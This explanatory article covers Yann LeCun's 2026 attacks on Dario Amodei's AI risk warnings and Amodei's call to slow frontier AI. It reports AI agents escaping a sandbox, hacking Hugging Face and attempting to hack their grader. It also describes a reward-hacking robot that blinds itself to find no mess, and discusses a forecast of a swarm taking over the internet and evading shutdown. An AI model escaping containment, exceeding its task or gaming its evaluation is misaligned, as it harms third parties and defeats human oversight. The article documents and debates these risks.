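# Yann LeCun's October 2026 attack on Dario Amodei's warnings about AI and human extinction

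## Who are Yann LeCun and Dario Amodei, and what do they disagree about?

Yann LeCun and Dario Amodei are artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who disagree in public about whether AI could destroy humanity. LeCun, a French computer scientist, won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and chairs AMI Labs, a Paris research company. Amodei, an American with a doctorate in biophysics, is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. On 1 October, LeCun told Fortune that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and that Amodei was "completely deluded", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

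LeCun's insult got the headline, but it came out of a technical disagreement with Amodei that had been running for some time. The two men are also closer on at least one point than either would probably like to admit.

### Yann LeCun

LeCun became known in the 1980s for his work on neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing elements, called neurons, which pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths, called weights. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights, example after example, until pictures of cats produce the output "cat", without anyone writing rules for recognising a cat.

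LeCun's main invention was the convolutional neural network, a design suited to images. A plain network has separate weights for every spot in a picture, so it must learn to recognize an edge separately at each position. A convolutional network slides one small set of weights across the whole picture, so once it learns a pattern in one corner, it can detect that pattern anywhere. Later layers combine edges into strokes, and strokes into whole shapes. LeCun was the first to train such a network on images of handwritten digits, according to ACM (2019), the computing society that gives the Turing Award. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) notes that the design still powers phone cameras, medical scans and driver-assistance systems.

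LeCun finished his doctorate in Paris in 1987, worked in Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, joined Bell Laboratories in 1988 and became a professor at New York University in 2003. Neural networks were then out of favour. ACM counts LeCun, Hinton and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio among the small group who kept working on them through the early 2000s, before the approach came to dominate the field. In 1986, Hinton and two co-authors had shown that backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error, lets a network discover its own ways of representing data. Bengio's 2000 work on representing words as long lists of numbers had a lasting effect on how computers handle language. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, and journalists often call them the "godfathers" of AI. Forlini observes that LeCun is now the only one of them who is not deeply concerned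 about the technology's risks.

LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013. He spent five years as founding director of its research laboratory, FAIR, and seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. LeCun considered large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, a dead end, but over those years Meta shifted its spending towards them. In 2025 Meta also placed him under Alexandr Wang, whom it had hired from Scale AI to run a new "superintelligence" unit, according to Channels TV's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Leaving For Startup* (2025). LeCun announced on 19 November 2025 that he would leave. He later said that Meta's exclusive focus on language models contributed to his decision, and that his doubts about them had made him unpopular there, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash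 over how close human-level intelligence really is*.

AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) followed in December 2025. LeCun is its executive chairman and has kept his professorship in New York, while Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive. The company is developing world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. It also lists "controllable and safe" among the properties it wants in its systems, so LeCun does care about safety as an engineering goal.

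### Dario Amodei

Amodei, who is 43, came to AI from biology. He earned his doctorate at Princeton and then studied cancer cells at Stanford. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he changed fields in 2014 because he had become convinced AI would eventually be the most effective way to speed up medical research. He worked first at the Chinese company Baidu and then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories.

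His interest in the risks dates from this period. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that arises when people design a machine learning system badly. Their running example was an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- If its designers reward it only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way.
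- If they reward it for an office free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none.
- It should throw away stray candy wrappers and put stray cellphones aside, but its designers cannot check every such decision.
- While trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- Habits that it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues expected AI to be "overwhelmingly beneficial", and they thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines.

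Later in 2016 Amodei moved to OpenAI, where he led a safety team and a team that studied scaling laws, the regular patterns in how language models improve as developers add data, computing power and parameters. He became vice president of research and worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, predecessors of OpenAI's ChatGPT. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. Amodei was therefore developing language models during the years when LeCun was giving up on them.

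Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 after a conflict with its leadership, and in 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public in November 2026, states that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity".

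*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defends Anthropic's decision to build a technology it fears. Amodei argues that if careful developers stay out, the world either loses the benefits of AI or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments. Anthropic's plan has been to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and so "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Amodei calls this a race to the top. It is supposed to work partly through hiring. When a recruit says that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few such messages other companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that Anthropic has more influence on its competitors when it leads them, but that a leader also speeds up the whole field.

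### The terms of the dispute

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions, reason and act. Given the words "The capital of France is", it should assign a high probability to "Paris". Claude is an LLM, and ChatGPT runs on others.

An agent is an AI model that takes many steps towards a goal by using software tools, with little human direction. A chatbot asked why a program crashes will offer an explanation, whereas an agent may read the code, change it, run the tests and try again if they fail. A swarm is many agents that work on one task and communicate with each other. Swarms have ordinary commercial uses. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had used a swarm to build and run a web browser for a week with no human help.

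Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. To find out how well a model can break into computers, for instance, a company might let it attack a few dummy machines that are cut off from the internet. If somebody has left a connection open, the attack may reach machines that belong to someone else.

Alignment is how far an AI system's behaviour and goals match what its developers and users intend. The cleaning robot that disables its own vision is misaligned. Its designers wanted a clean office but rewarded something slightly different, and the robot pursued what they rewarded. A robot can do this without malice or even much intelligence. Misalignment is a different fault from a sandbox that fails to contain an agent, though one incident can involve both. A good part of the argument between LeCun and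 Amodei is about which fault is to blame.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta released its Llama models this way while LeCun worked there. Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters to itself and sells access to the model. The difference matters for safety because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, or monitor how they use it.

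An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A lasting takeover by machines that left people alive but powerless would count. A cyberattack that shut down the internet for a month would be a catastrophe but wouldn't count, since people would recover. This distinction is easy to miss when comparing the two men. The most specific danger in Amodei's September essay is a swarm that takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to follow if AI grows more powerful without guardrails, while LeCun's best-known answer is about extinction.

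### Four questions in one quarrel

LeCun and Amodei disagree about whether today's AI systems are dangerous, whether future ones could be, whether developers can prevent the harm, and whether it helps to warn the public. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others. A passenger jet could kill everyone on board but hardly ever does, because engineers and inspectors work hard to prevent it, and whether an airline's chief executive should talk about crashes on television is a separate question. The questions also call for different evidence. Incident reports, for example, are useful for judging the danger of present systems but of little use for judging how the public reacts to warnings.

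The main evidence about today's systems is a series of rogue AI incidents in the summer of 2026, in which agents acted outside the limits their developers meant to set. In the most serious, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reports that LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents and attributes them to poor human oversight and system design. Amodei grants that the July incident hurt nobody and cost little, but he thinks a more capable, similarly misaligned swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage.

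They disagree most sharply about future AI systems. The Korean journalist 박 reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026) that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on 12 October, called an AI takeover science fiction. LeCun said that AI will improve gradually, in one field after another, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear and rule humanity. Amodei worries that an AI swarm able to take over the entire internet could be 6 to 12 months away, because AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI.

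Some of this gap comes from different expectations of language models. Both men spoke in January 2026 at Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum meets. LeCun said language models would never reach humanlike intelligence, while Amodei predicted that AI would do "Nobel-level" scientific research in several fields within two years, according to Kahn. Anyone who shares LeCun's expectation will find Amodei's timetable absurd, whatever they think about AI safety.

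LeCun and Amodei come closest to agreeing on prevention. LeCun describes the summer's incidents as "totally preventable", and in Seoul he said that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jet aircraft. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero, if companies slow down enough to make those choices well. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. They disagree about how hard preventing harm is and whether developers can do it at their present speed.

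LeCun thinks chief executives who say AI could kill everyone are doing something "incredibly destructive" to both a frightened public and the AI industry. Amodei thinks society gets better at overseeing AI companies when they share detailed analyses of the risks, and he has kept up his warnings even though he knows critics call them hype.

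## What did LeCun say in the interview, and had he said it before?

LeCun had already called Amodei deluded more than a year before Fortune interviewed him. The interview appeared three weeks after Amodei's essay, but none of LeCun's known remarks in it show that he was replying to the essay.

### The interview

Emily Forlini, Fortune's senior AI reporter, interviewed LeCun one evening in a SoHo café near AMI Labs' New York office. Her article mixes his remarks with background, and journalists often rearrange conversations, so he may not have said things in the order they appear.

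Fortune's headline applies "zero concerns" to human extinction, but in the article the phrase refers to the summer's rogue AI incidents. LeCun is "not worried at all" about extinction, which is just as strong, so the headline barely misrepresents his view of it. But it leaves out his bolder claim, which is that he has no concerns about agents that broke into another company's computers. That takes more confidence than doubting that AI will kill everyone, which many people do.

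LeCun's reason was that the agents had followed their instructions and had got out because their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He blamed OpenAI's handling of the agents rather than the AI, so "zero concerns" can't mean that he approved of that handling. Forlini cites two people who agree with parts of this. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face hack. A safety researcher at OpenAI had also complained about the laboratories' grasp of security but, unlike LeCun, found it alarming and named it as one of the main reasons why AI may do "great harm to the world".

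LeCun then said that people who work on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He made clear that he meant effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes AI risk. He called EA "super toxic" and a "complete disaster", and said that "paranoia" leads its followers inside AI laboratories to make bad decisions. EA had been in the news for weeks. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI employee, had written in a widely shared post that staff at these companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

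"Apparently people are having mental issues," LeCun said. Forlini connects this remark to a Financial Times report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress because they feared their work could cause serious harm. Such distress is decent evidence that people sincerely believe in the danger, but it is not evidence either way about whether they are right.

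Amodei first comes up here, as an example of EA's influence. Forlini explains that Amodei and many of Anthropic's founders have sympathised with EA ideas and gone to EA events, that Amodei denies being an adherent, and that Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views. LeCun brought up Amodei's family connection to Open Philanthropy, a funder close to EA that is now called Coefficient Giving. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it. LeCun said Amodei "tries to distance himself" from Open Philanthropy, "but he's totally into it", then added, "I think he's completely deluded." Forlini reports that LeCun also called Amodei "crazy" later in the interview.

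The next passage in the article is LeCun's complaint about chief executives who say that AI can kill us all. He named Amodei and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and called such statements "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

Two Argentine journalists report other remarks from the interview. Bruno (2026), in *Está delirando*, writes that LeCun was more concerned about large technology companies influencing regulation to protect themselves from new competitors than about extinction. Blanco (2026), in *Yann LeCun llama 'deluded' y 'crazy' a Dario Amodei*, writes that LeCun granted that Amodei is "honest" and probably does what he thinks best for his company, which was then preparing to go public. This is weak evidence, because Blanco was writing for a web-hosting company's blog and quotes only one word. If the quotation is accurate, LeCun had softened on one point, since in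 2025 he had offered dishonesty as a possible explanation of Amodei's behaviour.

### Was he answering the September essay?

Forlini's account of the "completely deluded" remark doesn't mention the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The subject at that moment was Open Philanthropy. It is less clear what prompted LeCun to say "crazy". *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun* (Edwards, 2026) and *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) both place the word later in the interview, but neither includes the question he was answering. He may well have had the essay in mind, though nobody has shown that he did.

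It is also unclear what LeCun thinks Amodei is "deluded" about. Taken with the sentence before it, the word could have meant that Amodei deceives himself about how close he is to Open Philanthropy, or that he has absorbed EA beliefs about AI that LeCun considers false. The second reading is more likely, because when LeCun used the same word in 2025, he said the delusion was about the danger and power of current AI systems. On that reading, the insult does apply to what the essay argues, but it repeats a view LeCun already held and doesn't respond to the essay itself.

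As other journalists retold the interview, they changed what the insults were about. In Fortune's newsletter three hours after the article appeared, Edwards still tied "deluded" to Amodei's views on effective altruism, and the following day Constantin still mentioned the insult alongside Open Philanthropy. But the newsletter's headline also had LeCun saying that Amodei "doesn't understand cybersecurity", whereas Forlini reports that he made this complaint about many AI laboratories. Blanco repeated the complaint and presented the clash as largely about Anthropic's understanding of cybersecurity. Bruno wrote that LeCun had attacked Amodei for his warnings about advanced AI. On 25 November, Faisal (2026) wrote in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* that LeCun had called Amodei deluded and crazy "over AI-risk warnings", and did not mention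 effective altruism when describing the October interview.

That summary is a defensible description of what divides the two men. Bruno and Faisal both refer to Amodei's warnings in general, and neither names the September essay. Anyone who had read the essay that month would naturally assume LeCun was responding to it, and would credit him with rebutting arguments that he is not known to have addressed in the interview.

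### The quarrel up to the summer of 2026

LeCun has held the same view of the extinction risk from AI for years. In June 2023 he called an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023).

LeCun's sharpest early attack on Amodei himself came in mid-2025, when LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist. On Threads, Meta's social network, a user asked whether Amodei was a "doomer", a hyper of AI, or both. LeCun replied that Amodei was a doomer who nevertheless "keeps working on 'AGI'" (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, LeCun saw only two explanations. Either Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt",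 or he had a "huge superiority complex" and believed only he was enlightened enough to have access to AI. LeCun added that Amodei was "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems".

Most people who thought a machine might kill everyone would not build it, so Amodei's decision to build AI does need explaining. But LeCun's list of explanations leaves out Amodei's own, which is that careful developers shouldn't leave the field to others. A person can believe that honestly and without thinking that everyone else is stupid. LeCun could reply that this is the same superiority complex stated more politely, because it still requires Amodei to trust himself with AI more than he trusts other people. That would be fair to argue about, but it is a much weaker charge than "morally corrupt".

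By November 2025 LeCun was describing the warnings as a tactic. Anthropic had reported a large cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and the US senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun then accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to stoke fear and obtain rules that would put open models at a disadvantage, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Regulatory capture means that an industry or company shapes rules to serve its own interest. LeCun made a similar accusation against Amodei in the spring of 2026, in an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt titled *The entire industry is digging the same trench*.

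In the same interview, LeCun said he doesn't consider language models intelligent, so "I don't see them as dangerous". He seemed to say the reverse in a lecture at Brown University around the same time. He told the audience that almost no current agents can predict the results of their own actions, that choosing actions without predicting their results is a very bad way to do it, and that "it might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026).

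Both conclusions start from the idea that these systems don't understand the world. They are compatible if LeCun had different dangers in mind. A system with no grasp of consequences would struggle to plot a takeover but could easily delete somebody's files. This reading of the Brown lecture also fits what he told Forlini about the summer's incidents, which he regards as accidents that better engineering would have prevented. But "zero concerns" looks like an overstatement of his own position, because he has also said that nearly everyone in the field is building agents in a way that might be dangerous.

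They next clashed over Amodei's claim that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. LeCun wrote on X that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing about the effects of technological revolutions on the labour market", according to *'Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...'* (Business Today, 19 April 2026). He told people not to listen to Altman, Bengio, Hinton or himself on the subject either, and to ask economists who had spent their careers on it. Despite its tone, this is his most careful attack, because he also disclaims his own authority on the subject. When a user pointed out that Amodei's comments came from an old interview, LeCun answered that they were "still wrong, destructive, and dangerous".

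Business Today also reports LeCun's reaction to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had reportedly held back because of its cybersecurity capabilities. He dismissed the affair as "BS from self-delusion". This was a different charge from the one he had made five months earlier, in November, when he accused companies like Anthropic of frightening people for gain.

In May LeCun told Axios that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. Reports again differed, this time on what he had called "extremely destructive". Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) applies the phrase to fears of extinction, while the headline on Angelo (2026), *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*, applies it to executives who exaggerate job losses. He probably meant both,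 since he tends to treat them as one bad habit.

In June, at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, he made the same criticism of most of Silicon Valley. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he called people who believe bigger language models will lead to superintelligence "LLM pilled" and said the industry's consensus rests on "a bit of a delusion". Before the interview with Forlini, then, LeCun had already used some form of the word "delusion" about Amodei, Anthropic's handling of one of its models and the industry's main research programme.

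### Seoul and "medieval obscurantism"

LeCun came closer to answering Amodei's proposal on 12 October, at a discussion of industrial AI in a Seoul hotel. 박 contrasts his remarks with Amodei's and Altman's concerns about losing control of AI, which had led to talk of slowing its development. 박 reports that LeCun opposed a slowdown, saying, among other reasons, that present-day AI isn't clever enough to control humanity. The article doesn't quote him naming Amodei or the essay.

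On Sunday 22 November, days after Anthropic went public, LeCun again criticized Amodei by name. He wrote on X that ever since GPT-2 Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and so that Amodei would stay in control. LeCun called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic, which he said had served to keep control of the dogma. He also claimed that Amodei had left OpenAI because he wasn't going to have control there. He added that effective altruism "basically owns Anthropic" and is "a messianic cult that wants to save humanity from itself". Faisal gives these quotations and reports that the post LeCun was replying to had nearly a million views by Monday morning.

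That post contained a video, more than three years old, of Amodei testifying to Congress. *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人：中世纪邪教* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, cites a technology blog that traced the footage to a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 25 July 2023. Amodei told the senators that once a developer releases a model in an uncontrolled way, it is "entirely out of your hands". In the passages that 观察者网 and Faisal quote, he does not ask for a ban. The Chinese headline combines two separate insults by LeCun into "medieval cult".

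In April LeCun attacked an old interview, and in November he attacked testimony from 2023. He often responds to whatever is circulating that day, so the date of an attack, including the one in October, is poor evidence of what Amodei had most recently published.

His reference to GPT-2 goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced the model but released only a reduced version, saying people might use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. 观察者网 sides with LeCun and cites a New Scientist analysis, published the day after the announcement, that called the fears exaggerated. It also cites a test in which Cornell researchers rated the credibility of the model's text out of ten. A middle-sized version, released that August, scored 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The scores suggest that withholding the full model once the middle-sized one was out achieved very little, but they don't show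 that the worry was silly, since both versions produced fairly credible text. A company's decision to withhold its own model also doesn't show that it plans to outlaw everyone else's.

### What changed and what stayed the same

Between 2023 and late 2026, LeCun did not change his view of the extinction risk or his view that Amodei badly misjudges AI. Faisal says the November post went further than the October interview because in it LeCun treats safety advocacy as a bid for market control. The post did go further than what LeCun had told Fortune about Amodei personally, but he had made much the same accusation against Anthropic a year earlier.

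LeCun has been much less consistent about Amodei's motives. In mid-2025 he said Amodei was dishonest, corrupt or convinced of his own superiority, and also deluded. In October 2026 he called him deluded and, if Blanco is right, honest. Seven weeks later he said Amodei had been exaggerating the dangers since 2019 in order to stay in control. These can't all be true in their plain sense, because a man deluded about a danger believes his own warnings and wouldn't know he was overstating it. The most coherent version is that Amodei has a superiority complex. Somebody who sincerely thinks AI is dangerous, and trusts few people with it, might well want to restrict it and might talk up the danger to get his way. If that is LeCun's considered view, he accepts that Amodei is sincere and disputes only whether he is right about the danger.

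LeCun has also become somewhat more positive about what language models can do, without changing his estimate of the danger. In 2025, according to The Decoder's summary, he held that they struggle with basic logic and are incapable of complex planning. At VivaTech a year later, he called them useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding. In Seoul, he said that current AI merely reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is awkward for his claim to Handelsblatt that language models are safe because they aren't intelligent, since breaking into computers is largely a matter of software.

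### Has Amodei replied?

Amodei has apparently not responded, at least not to LeCun directly. Blanco found no public response to the interview by 2 October, and Faisal found none to the November post by the 25th.

Amodei had denied the central charge of that post before LeCun made it again. In a blog post on 27 July 2026 he wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Faisal lists what the company does ask for:

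- mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed
- tighter controls on the export of powerful AI chips to China
- action against "distillation" on an industrial scale, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of somebody else's

The denial contradicts LeCun's claim that Amodei wants open models made illegal, and LeCun doesn't address the denial in the posts that Faisal quotes. It doesn't settle the dispute, though, because strict enough tests could keep some open models off the market.

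Amodei was much less reserved when Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made an accusation close to LeCun's claim that Amodei has a superiority complex. Huang said that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" in the summer of 2025. Anthropic told the magazine that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI, and that he had argued for a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic.

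## What did Amodei warn of in September 2026?

Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could become able to take over the entire internet, and he asked AI companies to slow down. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. The AI industry calls its most capable current models the "frontier". Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of their capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work keeps up. He expected progress to "still seem fast".

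### From January to September

In January Amodei had been much more hesitant. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) he told readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent and had demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He wanted governments to begin with limited rules, because regulation often backfires and because it coerces people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. He saw "a decent chance" that the world would eventually need much stronger action, but he first wanted stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than anyone had in January.

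The September essay is easiest to read as claiming that this evidence now exists. Amodei had been moving toward this view for months. In June he wrote that government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July he and more than 1,100 other employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the immediate objections: that the request was regulatory capture, that it was virtue signalling, that it was naive about China, and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Critics raised most of these again in September.

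Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, and he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post, which had 172 million views, and the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger said that Coxon was right about what AI researchers believe, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

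Amodei's essay appeared four days later. Coxon's post may well have hastened it, but the idea of pacing did not come from the scandal, because Amodei had already called for much the same thing in a statement he signed in July.

### The argument, step by step

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he says has begun across the industry. The other is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. From these he argues for a slowdown, mixing observations, extrapolations and value judgements without labelling them.

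| Step in the argument | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. | Observation |
| The main cause is AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. | Interpretation of that observation |
| A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack, and milder incidents happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. | Observation |
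| A more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. | Extrapolation |
| Within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. | Extrapolation with a date |
| The damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails. | Extrapolation |
| An extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk. | Extrapolation about the progress of research |
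| Slower progress towards AI's benefits is a price worth paying, but letting authoritarian states take the lead is not. | Value judgement |

Amodei's account of the July incident includes some interpretation. The agents did attack other people's computers, but Amodei also describes them as a fanatically devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. In LeCun's view, the agents followed instructions inside a badly built sandbox.

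The forecast concerns a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker has infected and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. A persistent botnet survives attempts to remove it. Amodei thinks one covering the whole internet could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He reaches this conclusion by assuming that misalignment stays roughly constant while capabilities grow. The agents would need to become better at hacking, but no more hostile than they were in July. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but developers might train the July behaviour out of their models or build sandboxes the agents can't escape. Defenders will also have better AI, and could repair weaknesses faster than a swarm finds them. On the other hand, misalignment might get worse as models improve, in which case Amodei has been too optimistic.

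The forecast will also be hard to score. Its window runs from March to September 2027, but Amodei says only that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover and gives no probability. If no takeover happens by then, people who think he is wrong will have seen what they expected, but he can still say that capable swarms existed and didn't attempt one, or that pacing worked.

Amodei is not forecasting extinction here, since people would recover from even a botnet on that scale. The press conflated the two dangers almost at once. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, set the botnet forecast beside a television interview in which Coxon said he expected AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. Coxon did link the dangers, saying that a kill switch would probably still work on many AI systems but might fail against a swarm hacking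 across the internet. If people couldn't shut the swarm down, and AI later became able to design biological weapons or control drones, a damaging botnet could turn into something much worse. Each of those conditions needs its own evidence. A person can accept the botnet forecast and still reject extinction, so LeCun's lack of worry about extinction does not address the botnet forecast.

### Why now and not in 2023?

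In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the largest AI models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of the day couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If a slowdown gave researchers even a year or two before models reach critical capabilities, he thinks they could use it to reduce the danger greatly.

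This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Amodei changed his mind just to follow fashion. It is less convincing about 2023, because Amodei also wants pacing to give society time to deliberate, and legislatures could have used three more years however limited the models were.

Amodei's reasoning also has the awkward consequence that somebody must know when models are about to become too dangerous. If researchers learn more from models as the models become more dangerous, the best time to slow down is shortly before that point. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes this with a metaphor he recalls in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). A driver in thick fog knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. In this metaphor, Amodei proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 50, while Häggström thinks the driver should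 stop.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order. The only step Anthropic could take alone was to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei named METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

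The rest of the plan depends on this, since a promise to slow down means little if nobody can see whether a company keeps it. Sam Altman replied the same day, promising that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his reply in full. By November Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. David Karpf, a critic of technology executives, thinks the comparison fails. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that banks listen to supervisors because a government can punish them. He thinks the evaluators are more like Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. The evaluators' right to publish does distinguish them from Arthur Andersen, because an embarrassing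 report could influence customers, employees and legislators. But Karpf is right that evaluators with no power to punish a company can't make it stop.

### Agreement among democracies

Amodei next wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If several companies agree to delay their better products, customers get less than competition would have given them, whatever the companies' reasons. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised this problem in June, after the Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company, discussed a coordinated slowdown.

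The industry's leaders backed Amodei within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at lunchtime, and by evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Mok thought the messages looked almost coordinated. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that the White House pushed back.

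David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that the two companies are the frontier, so if they don't want superintelligence to exist, they can simply agree not to make it. Sacks refused what he thought they wanted in exchange, which was a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay when their products cause harm. He also doubted METR's independence.

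Suspicion of the antitrust request extended beyond Trump's allies. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, in the Washington Monthly, a magazine that generally criticises corporate power from the left.

Sacks has a point about Anthropic, which needs nobody's permission to slow its own work, but his advice is less helpful on coordination. If either company slows alone, the other takes the lead. Slowing together would require an agreement that might break the law, and Sacks opposes the waiver that would make it legally safe. Lawsuits deter ordinary harms better than they deter the loss of the internet, because a company can't pay for damage larger than its assets.

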